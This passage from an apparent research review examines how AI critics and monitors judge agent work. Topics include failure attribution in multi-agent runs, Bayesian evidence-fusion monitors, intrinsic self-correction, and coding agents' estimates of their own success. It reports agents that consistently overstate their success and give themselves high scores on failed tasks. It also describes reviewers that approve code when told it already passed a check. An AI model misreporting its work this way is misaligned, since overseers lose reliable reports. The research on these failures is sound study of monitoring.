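Human annotators rejected about a third or more of the baseline critic's suggestions. This suggests that at least some of its trouble came from giving poor advice, not just from approving everything. Its near-zero effect on the specialised agents could mean that it rarely intervened, or that it intervened often and did as much harm as good. Counting its interventions, split by whether the run would otherwise have succeeded, would distinguish the two.

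### Finding the step that went wrong

A separate experiment tested whether the memory, without the fast monitor, could identify the step that caused a failed run. The failures came from Who&When, a benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They define the decisive error as the earliest step at which a correct action would have turned the failure into a success. Three experts annotated 184 failures. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on the task, and they were unsure about 15 to 30% of their first-round labels.

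Fifty-eight of the failures came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and 126 came from teams that an algorithm assembled. Sun and colleagues tested five models on both groups, with and without the memory. To keep the test cases out of the memory, they built it from one group and tested on the other.

| Model | Hand-built: plain | Hand-built: with memory | Generated: plain | Generated: with memory |
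|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 5.2 | 15.5 | 19.1 | 44.4 |
| GPT-4o | 5.2 | 22.4 | 14.3 | 38.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.6 | 24.1 | 27.0 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5 | 19.0 | 29.3 | 14.3 | 50.8 |

The figures are the percentages of runs in which the model named the exact step. All ten improved, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models also had to name the agent at fault. The memory helped less with that task, and three of the ten cases did not change.

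These gains are much larger than the differences on the search benchmarks, and both sides of each comparison use the same judging model. Guessing by position cannot explain them. Naagarajan and Streif (2026) calculated in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* that always naming the last step is right 12% of the time on the hand-built group, and always naming the first is right 16% of the time on the generated group. But there are two reasons to expect a smaller benefit elsewhere.

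The plain models may have scored low because of how they read the runs. Zhang and colleagues compared giving GPT-4o a whole run at once with showing it one step at a time and asking after each whether a mistake had occurred. On the generated group, when GPT-4o also had the correct answer to the question, the step-by-step method raised its accuracy from 12.5% to 25.5%. Sun and colleagues do not state which method their plain models used. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with simple prompts. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step, found the decisive error in 32% of the generated runs and 19% of the hand-built ones. GPT-5 with the memory still did better on both groups, but its lead over Luna on the generated group is about half its lead over plain GPT-5.

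The memory and the test are also less separate than they appear. Zhang and colleagues drew the tasks for both groups from the same two benchmarks, GAIA and AssistantBench. A hand-built team and a generated one may have failed on the same question, so the memory could contain a diagnosis of a question that is also in the test. A stricter version would keep any question from appearing in both. The same three people also labelled both groups, so the memory may convey how they tend to choose among several plausible errors.

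Jin and colleagues avoided some of this with ReCast, a small network they trained on a language model's internal activations, using about 2,500 separate runs. It found the exact step of the error in 45% of generated runs and 33% of hand-built ones. GPT-5 with the memory scored higher on the generated runs but lower on the hand-built ones, where even the best monitors missed the step about two times in three.

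### Uncertainty and evidence without a critic

The DS-MCM study reports only what happened after the critic had given its advice, so it doesn't show how well uncertainty and evidence predict failure by themselves. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov et al., 2026) tests this directly. Its monitor estimates the probability that the answer in a finished trajectory is correct, without using a critic or changing the run.

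The evidence comes from simple checks on the agent's searches: whether each one ran, whether it returned anything, and whether it brought up documents or used queries that had not appeared earlier. The monitor also uses a measure of the model's uncertainty, such as the confidence that the model states in words. From past runs with known outcomes, it learns how common each observation $e_j$ is in successes and in failures. It then adds up the evidence in the form of log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of success divided by that of failure):

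$$\ln\frac{P(\text{success}\mid e)}{P(\text{failure}\mid e)} = \ln\frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} + \sum_j \ln\frac{P(e_j\mid\text{success})}{P(e_j\mid\text{failure})}$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a search finds a new document 90% of the time in successful runs and 60% of the time in failed ones. A search that finds something new then adds ln(0.9/0.6), or 0.41, to the log-odds of success, and one that finds nothing new adds ln(0.1/0.4), or −1.39. Starting from even odds, one search that finds something new and two that don't lower the probability of success to about 9%. If the agent then states high confidence, and that adds 1 to the log-odds, the probability rises only to about 20%. A prompted critic that relied on the confident final answer might well have passed this run.

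The sum treats the observations as independent, which they rarely are. If an agent repeats a failed query three times, it produces much the same evidence each time, but the sum counts it in full every time. Vazhentsev and colleagues also built a version that scales down the evidence from earlier steps. That version did best on interactive tasks such as customer service, but the simple sum did best on average in retrieval.

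They score their monitors with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how many wrong answers would be avoided by discarding the most suspicious ones. It is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect ranking. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several linked facts, the model's stated confidence scored 0.320, and combining it with the search checks raised this to 0.443. On BrowseComp-Plus, the checks scored 0.445 without any information about the model's uncertainty. This supports the idea behind DS-MCM that a monitor of search agents should cover the evidence as well as the agent, though the two monitors check different things. An agent that keeps retrieving the same five pages has uniform evidence, so DS-MCM may not flag it, whereas the search checks count every repeated search against it. Neither monitor reads the pages to check whether they support the answer.

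The benefit depends on informative checks. On another retrieval benchmark, CRAG, the checks did not record whether documents were new. They ranked answers no better than chance, and adding them to the model's stated confidence made the ranking worse.

Like DS-MCM, this monitor needs runs with known outcomes, but fewer of them: the simple version worked well after 30 to 50 runs. The version combined with stated confidence kept its accuracy, on average, when Vazhentsev and colleagues fitted it to one agent or dataset and applied it to another in the same field. They compared it with a prompted judge only on coding and simulated household tasks, so no one has yet compared this kind of monitor with a prompted critic in deep search when both have the same past runs available.

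## Models reviewing their own answers without outside information

In the simplest form of self-evaluation, a model answers a question, is prompted to review its answer, and may then change it. Unlike a critic of a search agent, it has no retrieved pages to consult. It also gets no feedback on whether its answer was right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

### The 2023 experiments

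Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They prompted each model to answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again using that feedback. They repeated the review in a second round. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains everyday questions with five options each.

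| Model | Task | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama-2 | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |
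| Llama-2 | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Every score fell after the models reviewed their own answers. All models except GPT-3.5 answered only 200 questions per task, so the drops of a few points for the two GPT-4 models could be due to chance, but the much larger drops for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 could not.

Earlier studies had reported large gains from the same procedure. Huang and colleagues found that some of them, including the Reflexion work, had used the known correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never reviewed a correct first answer and could not change it to a wrong one. Under this setup, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. Random guessing could produce most of that gain. Each question has five options, so when the first answer is wrong, two different guesses from the remaining four would include the right one half the time, bringing the score to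 87.9%.

Other gains came from a weak first prompt. On a constrained writing task from the Self-Refine paper, self-review raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 with the original prompts. When Huang and colleagues moved the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any review, and review lowered this to 75.1.

Review also has to be worth the extra computation, since one round takes three model calls. Using three calls to generate independent answers and taking the most common one, without any critique, raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

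### Kept answers and fixed answers

Whether review helps depends on how often the model keeps a right answer and how often it fixes a wrong one. If $a$ is the accuracy before review, $k$ the chance that a right answer stays right and $f$ the chance that a wrong one becomes right, the new accuracy is

$$a' = a\,k + (1-a)\,f$$

Suppose a model starts at 70% accuracy, and on review keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 10% of its wrong ones. Its new accuracy is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 69.5%. The model is twice as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still falls because it has more than twice as many right answers to spoil. With the same two rates, a model that started at 60% would rise to 61%.

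Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, worked out what happens when the review repeats. If $k$ and $f$ stay constant, accuracy stops changing when the answers lost in a round equal the answers gained. Setting $a' = a$ in the equation gives that level:

$$a^{*} = \frac{f}{1-k+f}$$

In the example, the final accuracy is 0.10/0.15, or 66.7%. Each round multiplies the remaining gap by $k - f = 0.85$, closing 15% of it. The starting accuracy doesn't affect the final level, so repeated review moves accuracy toward 66.7% whether it starts above or below. If a perfect outside signal protects every right answer, $k$ is 1 and accuracy approaches 100%, provided the model sometimes fixes an error. This is why the earlier results looked so good when review stopped once the model reached the known answer.

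Yang and colleagues found that these predictions closely matched the results of five rounds of review on eight models and eight datasets. The assumption of constant rates is still questionable. The wrong answers left after one review are probably the harder ones, so $f$ should fall in the next round.

### A model's verdicts against a sound checker

A model's accuracy after reviewing its own answer depends on both its ability to judge the answer and its ability to write a better one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated these abilities by choosing tasks that a simple program can check without error. In the Game of 24, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange stacked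 blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscured names.

GPT-4 proposed a solution, and a separate call to GPT-4 judged it. If the judge accepted the solution, the run ended. Otherwise, the next prompt included the critique and all earlier attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In a second setup, a sound checker replaced the critic and returned only a verdict. In a third, GPT-4 got no feedback and made up to 15 fresh attempts, stopping when the checker accepted one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in each task, out of 100. The last two columns come from a separate test of GPT-4's verdicts.

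| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound checker | Fresh attempts and checker | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 28 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 40 | 95.8% | 6.5% |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 68 | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 97.1% | 0.5% |

When GPT-4 checked graph colourings, it rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones, often citing edges that did not exist. Its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.49, about the same as random guessing.

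On the Game of 24, the critic's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.84, but self-critique still did not help. One reason is that a critic that seems adequate on single answers can be inadequate for deciding when to stop, because each wrong attempt is another chance for a mistaken approval. If each wrong attempt has a 10.4% chance of being accepted, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 15 is accepted is 81%.

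Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback matters little, because fresh attempts did about as well as attempts with feedback. The Blocksworld results don't fit this conclusion well. A checker that identified the first error in the plan raised the score to 87%, compared with 60% for one that indicated only whether the plan was correct. Blocksworld is also the only task where GPT-4's own critique helped.

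### Neutral prompts

*Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct reply to Huang and colleagues. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues argued that telling a model to "find problems" implies that there are some, so the model changes answers it should have kept. They also set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero.

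The wording of the prompt had a large effect. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 73.6% with the "find problems" prompt but rose to 84.6% with a neutral one. Across six datasets, the neutral prompt raised the average accuracy of each of four models by only 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

Temperature explains less of the difference between the two papers. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and both lost accuracy. With the mildest prompt, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on each task after two reviews. The two papers' results are therefore closer than their titles suggest, at least for this model.

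### Errors planted in a model's reasoning

Other work examines whether models correct themselves while still writing, before being asked to review their answer. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let a model write the first 100 tokens of a maths solution. Another model then inserted an error, such as a misplaced decimal point, and the first model continued from the altered text as if the text were its own.

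DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems at length before answering), solved 89% of GSM8K problems after the change, down from 96% without it. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no such training, fell from 96% to 43%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88% to 11%. These results show that models can recover without outside help, but the planted errors may be unusually easy to notice. Some contradicted a number in the question, whereas a model's own mistake usually follows from what it has learned.

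Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, compared a model's response to the same error in two places. In one condition, the error appeared at the end of the model's own reply, which the model could continue. In the other, it appeared in the user's message. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

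The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer in 60% of cases when the user makes the error, but in 15% when the error is its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. These models were evidently able to correct many of the errors but did not do so when the errors were their own.

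Tsui traces this blind spot to training data. Typical sets of example answers contain almost no passages where a writer makes a mistake and then corrects it, while data for reasoning models contains many. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89%, and training one model on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced it by 76%. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and sometimes a negative one.

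The 64.5% figure does not apply directly to prompted critics. Nobody asked these models to review anything, and the errors were planted. Tsui also presented models with errors that they had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Showing a critic its own work as someone else's therefore exposes some errors, but most of them survive. (Whether a model rates an action differently when the conversation presents it as its own is a separate question, covered in a later section.)

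In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that small models that interrupt themselves are generally not correcting an error, although the effect of "Wait" might suggest they are. When Qwen2.5-1.5B changed its approach partway through a maths problem, it was right 14% of the time, compared with 33% when it did not. Some of this difference may arise because models change course more on hard problems, but a gap of about 8 percentage points remained after the researchers controlled for the problem.

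Asking the same model to reconsider after it had finished raised its accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. It fixed about 23% of its wrong answers and made about 23% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because about two-thirds of its first answers were wrong. At the same rates, a model that started at 70% would have become less accurate.

### Results on newer models

The broad claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning no longer holds for problems whose answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest gains on satisfiability problems, which ask for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. A model can check a proposed solution one clause at a time. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, as it fixed nearly three-quarters of its wrong answers and changed no correct answers to wrong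 ones. Checking a graph colouring is similarly mechanical, so GPT-4's failure on that task is probably weak evidence about current models.

Review did not help the same model on multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. It changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy went from 35.0% to 34.5%. Gains were larger on subtasks whose answers two other models had rated easier to check. Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote using the same amount of computation, so Huang and colleagues' objection about extra computation still applies.

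Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*. They showed models an earlier answer and asked them to agree or disagree with it. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on multiple-choice maths questions rose from 94.8% to 95.3%, and the other four models in the main test did not improve. When asked to infer a film reviewer's rating from the review, all five moved further from the true rating. The prompt caused part of that harm, because a neutral version reduced it. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 followed the same pattern, while crowdworkers without special expertise improved on both tasks.

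On the maths questions, the models changed wrong answers at least three times as often as right ones, so they could detect some errors, but they were worse at correcting them. When Tao and colleagues told the models only that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time and GPT-4o 33%. Guessing among the three remaining options would also succeed 33% of the time.

Tao and colleagues argue that review without new information cannot reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. This claim seems too strong. A satisfiability problem contains everything needed to check a solution, so a second pass can do checks that the first skipped.

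The benefit of a second pass also depends on how much checking the first one did. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), reviewing its own code helped GPT-5.5 but hurt Claude Opus 4.7. The suggested explanation is that Claude, which took 86 seconds per task compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, had already caught most of the errors a reviewer could find. But when Opus 4.7 classified astronomical events in *AstroAlertBench* (2026), its second pass fixed errors without making any right answers wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed none of its classifications on that task, but rated its own reasoning higher the second time.

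A model that keeps almost every answer when reviewing its work is unlikely to introduce many errors, but it also improves little. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), Qwen3-8B got 783 of 1,000 maths questions right before reviewing its own answers and 788 after.

When much stronger models review their open-ended judgements, they still exchange right answers for wrong ones, as earlier models did. For *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) collected 248 decisions from research projects in which a senior scientist had corrected an AI agent's plan. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and two versions of GPT-5.6 read the project's records and chose between the original plan and the corrected one. They then reconsidered their choice twice without being told whether it was right.

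In the first review, the models corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong, which raised average accuracy from 39.2% to 44.0%. In the second, they corrected 264 and spoiled 305, and accuracy fell to 42.3%. Yang and colleagues' equation predicts that accuracy would have risen to 46% in the second review if the rates from the first had held. But the models corrected 19% of their wrong choices, down from 28% in the first review, as one would expect if they fix easier errors first. The researchers had selected decisions on which models' answers varied, so models probably switch less often on other decisions.

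The models did worse with the project records than with only the two plans, when their average accuracy was 55.8%. In one project, a small model had scored zero on some coding tasks, and the agent had noted that earlier checks ruled out a scoring fault. Opus 5 accepted this and chose to test a larger model. On its first review, it questioned the scoring program, which was faulty, and switched to the corrected plan. On its second review, it switched back, relying on a claim inconsistent with the project's code.

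## Coding agents estimating whether their own work succeeded

A critic that can tell whether finished work is correct is useful even if it can't repair anything, because a developer can accept the work the critic rates as likely correct and send the rest to a person. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate their chance of success before, during and after coding work. All three models' estimates were far higher than their actual success rates, and the estimates barely separated working code from failing code.

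### The same model as coder and assessor

Kaddour and colleagues took 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark made from real software projects. In each task, an agent must change a project's code, on average 107 lines across four files, and hidden tests check whether its patch (the set of changes) works. The agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

The assessor was a separate agent running on the same model. It could read files, search the code and look through the project's history, but could not run or change anything. Before the work, it had only the task description and the original code. During the work, it read the trajectory so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it received the task description and the finished patch. In a variant of this last assessment, it was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

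Each cell in the table gives the average predicted chance of success, followed by the AUROC.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70%, 0.62 | 73%, 0.58 | 61%, 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99%, 0.53 | 77%, 0.51 | 62%, 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64%, 0.64 | 61%, 0.55 | 47%, 0.64 |

### How far the predictions were off

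Predictions made after the work averaged 34 to 55 percentage points above the actual success rate. The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the predictions for failing patches put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for working patches put it below 30%.

After finishing their work, all three agents estimated their chance of success less accurately than a constant estimate would have. GPT's estimates had a Brier score of 0.40 (lower is better), whereas stating 35% every time would have scored 0.23. A constant estimate would have scored 0.17 compared with Gemini's 0.65, and 0.20 compared with Claude's 0.36. Self-preference does not explain the overconfidence, since GPT and Gemini also overrated each other's patches.

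Some of the "failed" patches may have been correct. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit by OpenAI, estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken, often because the tests require details that the task never mentions. Even in the extreme case where 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken and the tests rejected a correct patch in every one, the true success rates would be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. All three would still be overconfident, though Claude only slightly. The AUROC figures are less reliable, because an assessor's score drops when it approves a correct patch that the tests wrongly rejected.

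The size of the gap also depends on how hard the tasks are. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An assessor that predicted 75% for every task would have gone from extremely overconfident to slightly underconfident without getting any better at judging code.

Other coding studies also found overconfidence. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had models predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success, although most were better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to succeed. In *Blind Spots* (2026), which used command-line tasks, predictions made before the work exceeded actual success by 13 points for the open model GLM-5.2 and 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

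But newer models do not all overrate themselves. *AgentTime* (2026) had coding agents estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average and gave themselves high scores even on tasks they had failed. In a version that asked for the estimate in a separate turn, GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself, sometimes giving a score in the mid-90s to work that had earned less than 50%. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

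Part of the error may come from agents not knowing what the tests will check. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their scores less when they had more information about the task, and that letting them reason for longer made almost no difference.

### Why seeing the patch may hurt

In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, an assessor given the finished patch ranked outcomes slightly worse than one given only the task, even though it had more information. This held for all three models.

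The differences are too small to be conclusive. For GPT, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Claude's intervals, 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67, overlap almost as much. The intervals are wide mainly because there were few successes (35 for GPT, 27 for Claude and 22 for Gemini). Their width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so narrowing GPT's from about ±0.12 to ±0.03 would take some 1,600 tasks, more than twice as many as the benchmark's public set contains. The safer reading is that the patch did not help noticeably, which is still surprising.

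Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch anchors the assessor's estimate, because the assessor can then just check that the code looks reasonable instead of working out what makes the task hard. In their example, the task was to make the web browser qutebrowser support a new dark-mode option from the engine that displays its pages. Before the work, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success and identified the biggest risk as getting the engine's exact name for the setting right, which would be hard to find without an outside reference. After seeing the patch, which in fact failed, the assessor wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave an 82% chance.

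The example shows how anchoring could work, though the paper does not trace the failure to the setting's name. A patch has to contain some name, and a wrong one can look as convincing as the right one. Once the patch contains a name, the assessor may no longer check whether it is right. The assessor also runs on the same model as the coder, so it may be prone to the same guess.

One possible remedy is to have the assessor work out the right answer before it looks at the patch. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) uses a prompt that requires the agent to derive the expected result from the task description, then write a small script to check that its patch produces that result. The prompt warns against taking the expected result from the current code's output, and describes this mistake as the most common way for a wrong patch to pass review.

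### Doubt during the work

The assessors became less confident as the work went on. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three-quarters. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% over the same period, and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

This doubt appeared in nearly all runs, not mainly in those that were going to fail, so it gave developers little basis for stopping failing runs early. Claude's confidence dropped in 97% of runs, and it dropped more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). Its AUROC was 0.52 at the last two checkpoints, and GPT's stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 throughout. Gemini's rose from 0.49 to 0.64, which may be a real exception, but that result is based on only 22 successes.

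A likely reason is that unfinished work looks bad whether or not it will succeed. Halfway through a good run, an agent may have opened the wrong files, hit errors and left half the changes unwritten. The finished patch shows none of this, which may be why Claude's average estimate jumped from 17% near the end of the work to 61% after it. (In long web searches too, confidence becomes informative only near the end of a run, according to *Last Step Matters* (2026).)

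### Telling the assessor to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues observed that ordinary reviewers noted a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. The bug-finding prompt is a rough test of this self-confirmation. If reviewers approve bad patches because they never look for flaws, telling them to look should lower their scores for failing patches much more than for working ones.

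The prompt made them less generous. The share of failing patches that they gave at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one task, the agent had to make the library catalogue OpenLibrary return an additional identifier for each book. Its patch, which failed, added the identifier to the list of fields that the program fetches. The ordinary assessor found the patch consistent with the surrounding code and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding assessor traced the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the response, and gave 25%.

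The bug-finding assessors also took more steps per patch, averaging 23.4 compared with 12.7, and cost 52 cents instead of 23. Some of the improvement may therefore come from reading more code. The study did not include an ordinary assessor required to take as many steps, which would have separated the effect of looking for bugs from that of the extra steps.

### A shift or a signal

When most patches fail and the assessor is too optimistic, subtracting the same amount from every score improves calibration but doesn't help distinguish the patches that work from those that fail. The invented example below illustrates this with five patches, two of which work, so the true success rate is 40%.

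| Patch | Ordinary score | After a shift | After a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (works) | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| B (works) | 70% | 50% | 65% |
| C (fails) | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| D (fails) | 75% | 55% | 45% |
| E (fails) | 65% | 45% | 35% |
| Average | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both changes lower the average estimate by 20 points, which cuts the overconfidence from 35 points to 15. The shift lowers every patch's estimate by 20 points, so the ranking doesn't change and the AUROC stays at chance. The signal lowers the estimate by 5 points for each working patch and 30 for each failing one, which ranks both working patches above the failing ones.

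For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered the scores of working patches by 11 points and those of failing patches by 12. The ECE improved from 0.42 to 0.30, but the AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.55. Self-confirmation does not explain this result well, because a search for flaws should have lowered the scores of failing patches noticeably more. GPT may have responded to the prompt's tone, or found about as much to criticise in working patches as in failing ones.

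Rescaling the ordinary scores calibrated them better than the prompt did. Kaddour and colleagues used Platt scaling, which turns each score $s$ into a new probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(as+b)}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from patches with known outcomes. This reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. The figure is less impressive than it looks. When scores carry little information, the best fit is a nearly flat curve that gives every patch about the overall success rate, here 35%, which is well calibrated but no help in ranking them. As long as $a$ is positive, rescaling also leaves the order of the patches unchanged. The paper does not state whether the researchers tested the curve on tasks they had not used to fit it.

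The other two models may have become better at telling working patches from failing ones. Gemini's scores fell by 5 points for working patches and 18 for failing ones, and Claude's fell by 8 and 16. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57, and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. The difference between the two drops is not statistically significant for either model (p = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude), so the evidence for self-confirmation in these models is at most suggestive.

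Better calibration also did not mean better ranking when Kaddour and colleagues combined the estimates from before and after the work. Taking the lower of GPT's two estimates reduced the ECE to 0.32 but left the AUROC at 0.57. Taking the higher one gave an AUROC of 0.68, the best in the study, but an ECE of 0.44, worse than either estimate alone.

### Strictness in other code reviewers

Other studies of code review show the same distinction, many with newer models. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge short programs. The models rejected more correct code when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. The longer prompt raised the rejection rate for correct programs from 10.6%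 to 16.0%, while the acceptance rate for buggy ones barely changed, from 1.0% to 0.8%.

The reviewers already caught nearly every bug in these short programs, so a stricter prompt could not improve detection much. Farrag also examined the supposedly correct programs that reviewers had rejected and found 39 more with real defects, 29 of which a reviewer had named. With corrected labels, the stricter prompt raised the false rejection rate only from 3.7% to 5.9%.

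Model reviewers do much worse on larger changes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) had recent models judge finished changes to real projects without knowing who had written them. The models were right 53% of the time, little better than chance.

More effort can help a reviewer tell wrong patches from correct ones if it can run code. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches and let them write and run their own tests. All the patches had passed a benchmark's tests, but stronger tests had shown that 55 were wrong. Raising the effort setting from low to high cut Opus's acceptance of wrong patches from 67% to 45%, and Haiku's from 78% to 51%. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41% of the wrong patches and 9% of the correct ones, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.66.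 In most rejections of wrong patches, the reviewer named the defect that the stronger tests had found.

For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task may not have required what the failing test checked. Shen may also have a conflict of interest, because Shen works for Trust My Bot, which makes a system that uses such reviewers.

Reviewers' accuracy also depends on the quality of the evidence they receive. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that giving reviewers structured but unchecked evidence about a patch made them catch more defects but also reject more good patches, which looks like a general shift toward rejection. When the reviewers received the results of the official tests, five of six improved on both counts and two made no mistakes. This result is an upper limit because official tests are not available in real use.

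A prompt can also shift verdicts towards approval. In *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026), two models checked code for signs of poor design. When told in the prompt that the code had already passed an automated check, they reported almost no problems.

### Confirmation bias in choosing what to test

These reviewers judged existing work. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for confirmation bias earlier, when a model chooses which evidence to collect. It adapted an experiment that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. A participant sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, such as 2, 4, 6, and tries to discover the rule by proposing other triples and hearing whether they fit.

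Suppose the rule is "any three increasing numbers" and the participant guesses "even numbers that go up by two". Testing 8, 10, 12 gets a yes under either rule. Testing 1, 2, 3 is more useful because the answer is yes but would be no if the guess were right. In Wason's study, participants whose first announced rule was correct had run 1.79 tests that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for those whose first rule was wrong.

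Across eleven model configurations, the figure ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so all ran more confirming tests than contradicting ones. Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. One instructs the model to take a property of its last triple and test the opposite. In the six configurations that reasoned before answering, the two prompts raised the share of rules discovered from 42% to 56% on average. In the five that did not reason first, the prompt to test the opposite raised the average from 19% to 25%, while the other lowered it to 13%.

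The results give limited support to the idea behind the bug-finding prompt. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025. Confirming tests are also sometimes useful, because if the hidden rule is narrower than the guess, a triple that fits the guess can get a no and disprove it. Every test in the game also gets a truthful answer, whereas Kaddour and colleagues' assessors had to decide by reading whether a suspected bug was real.

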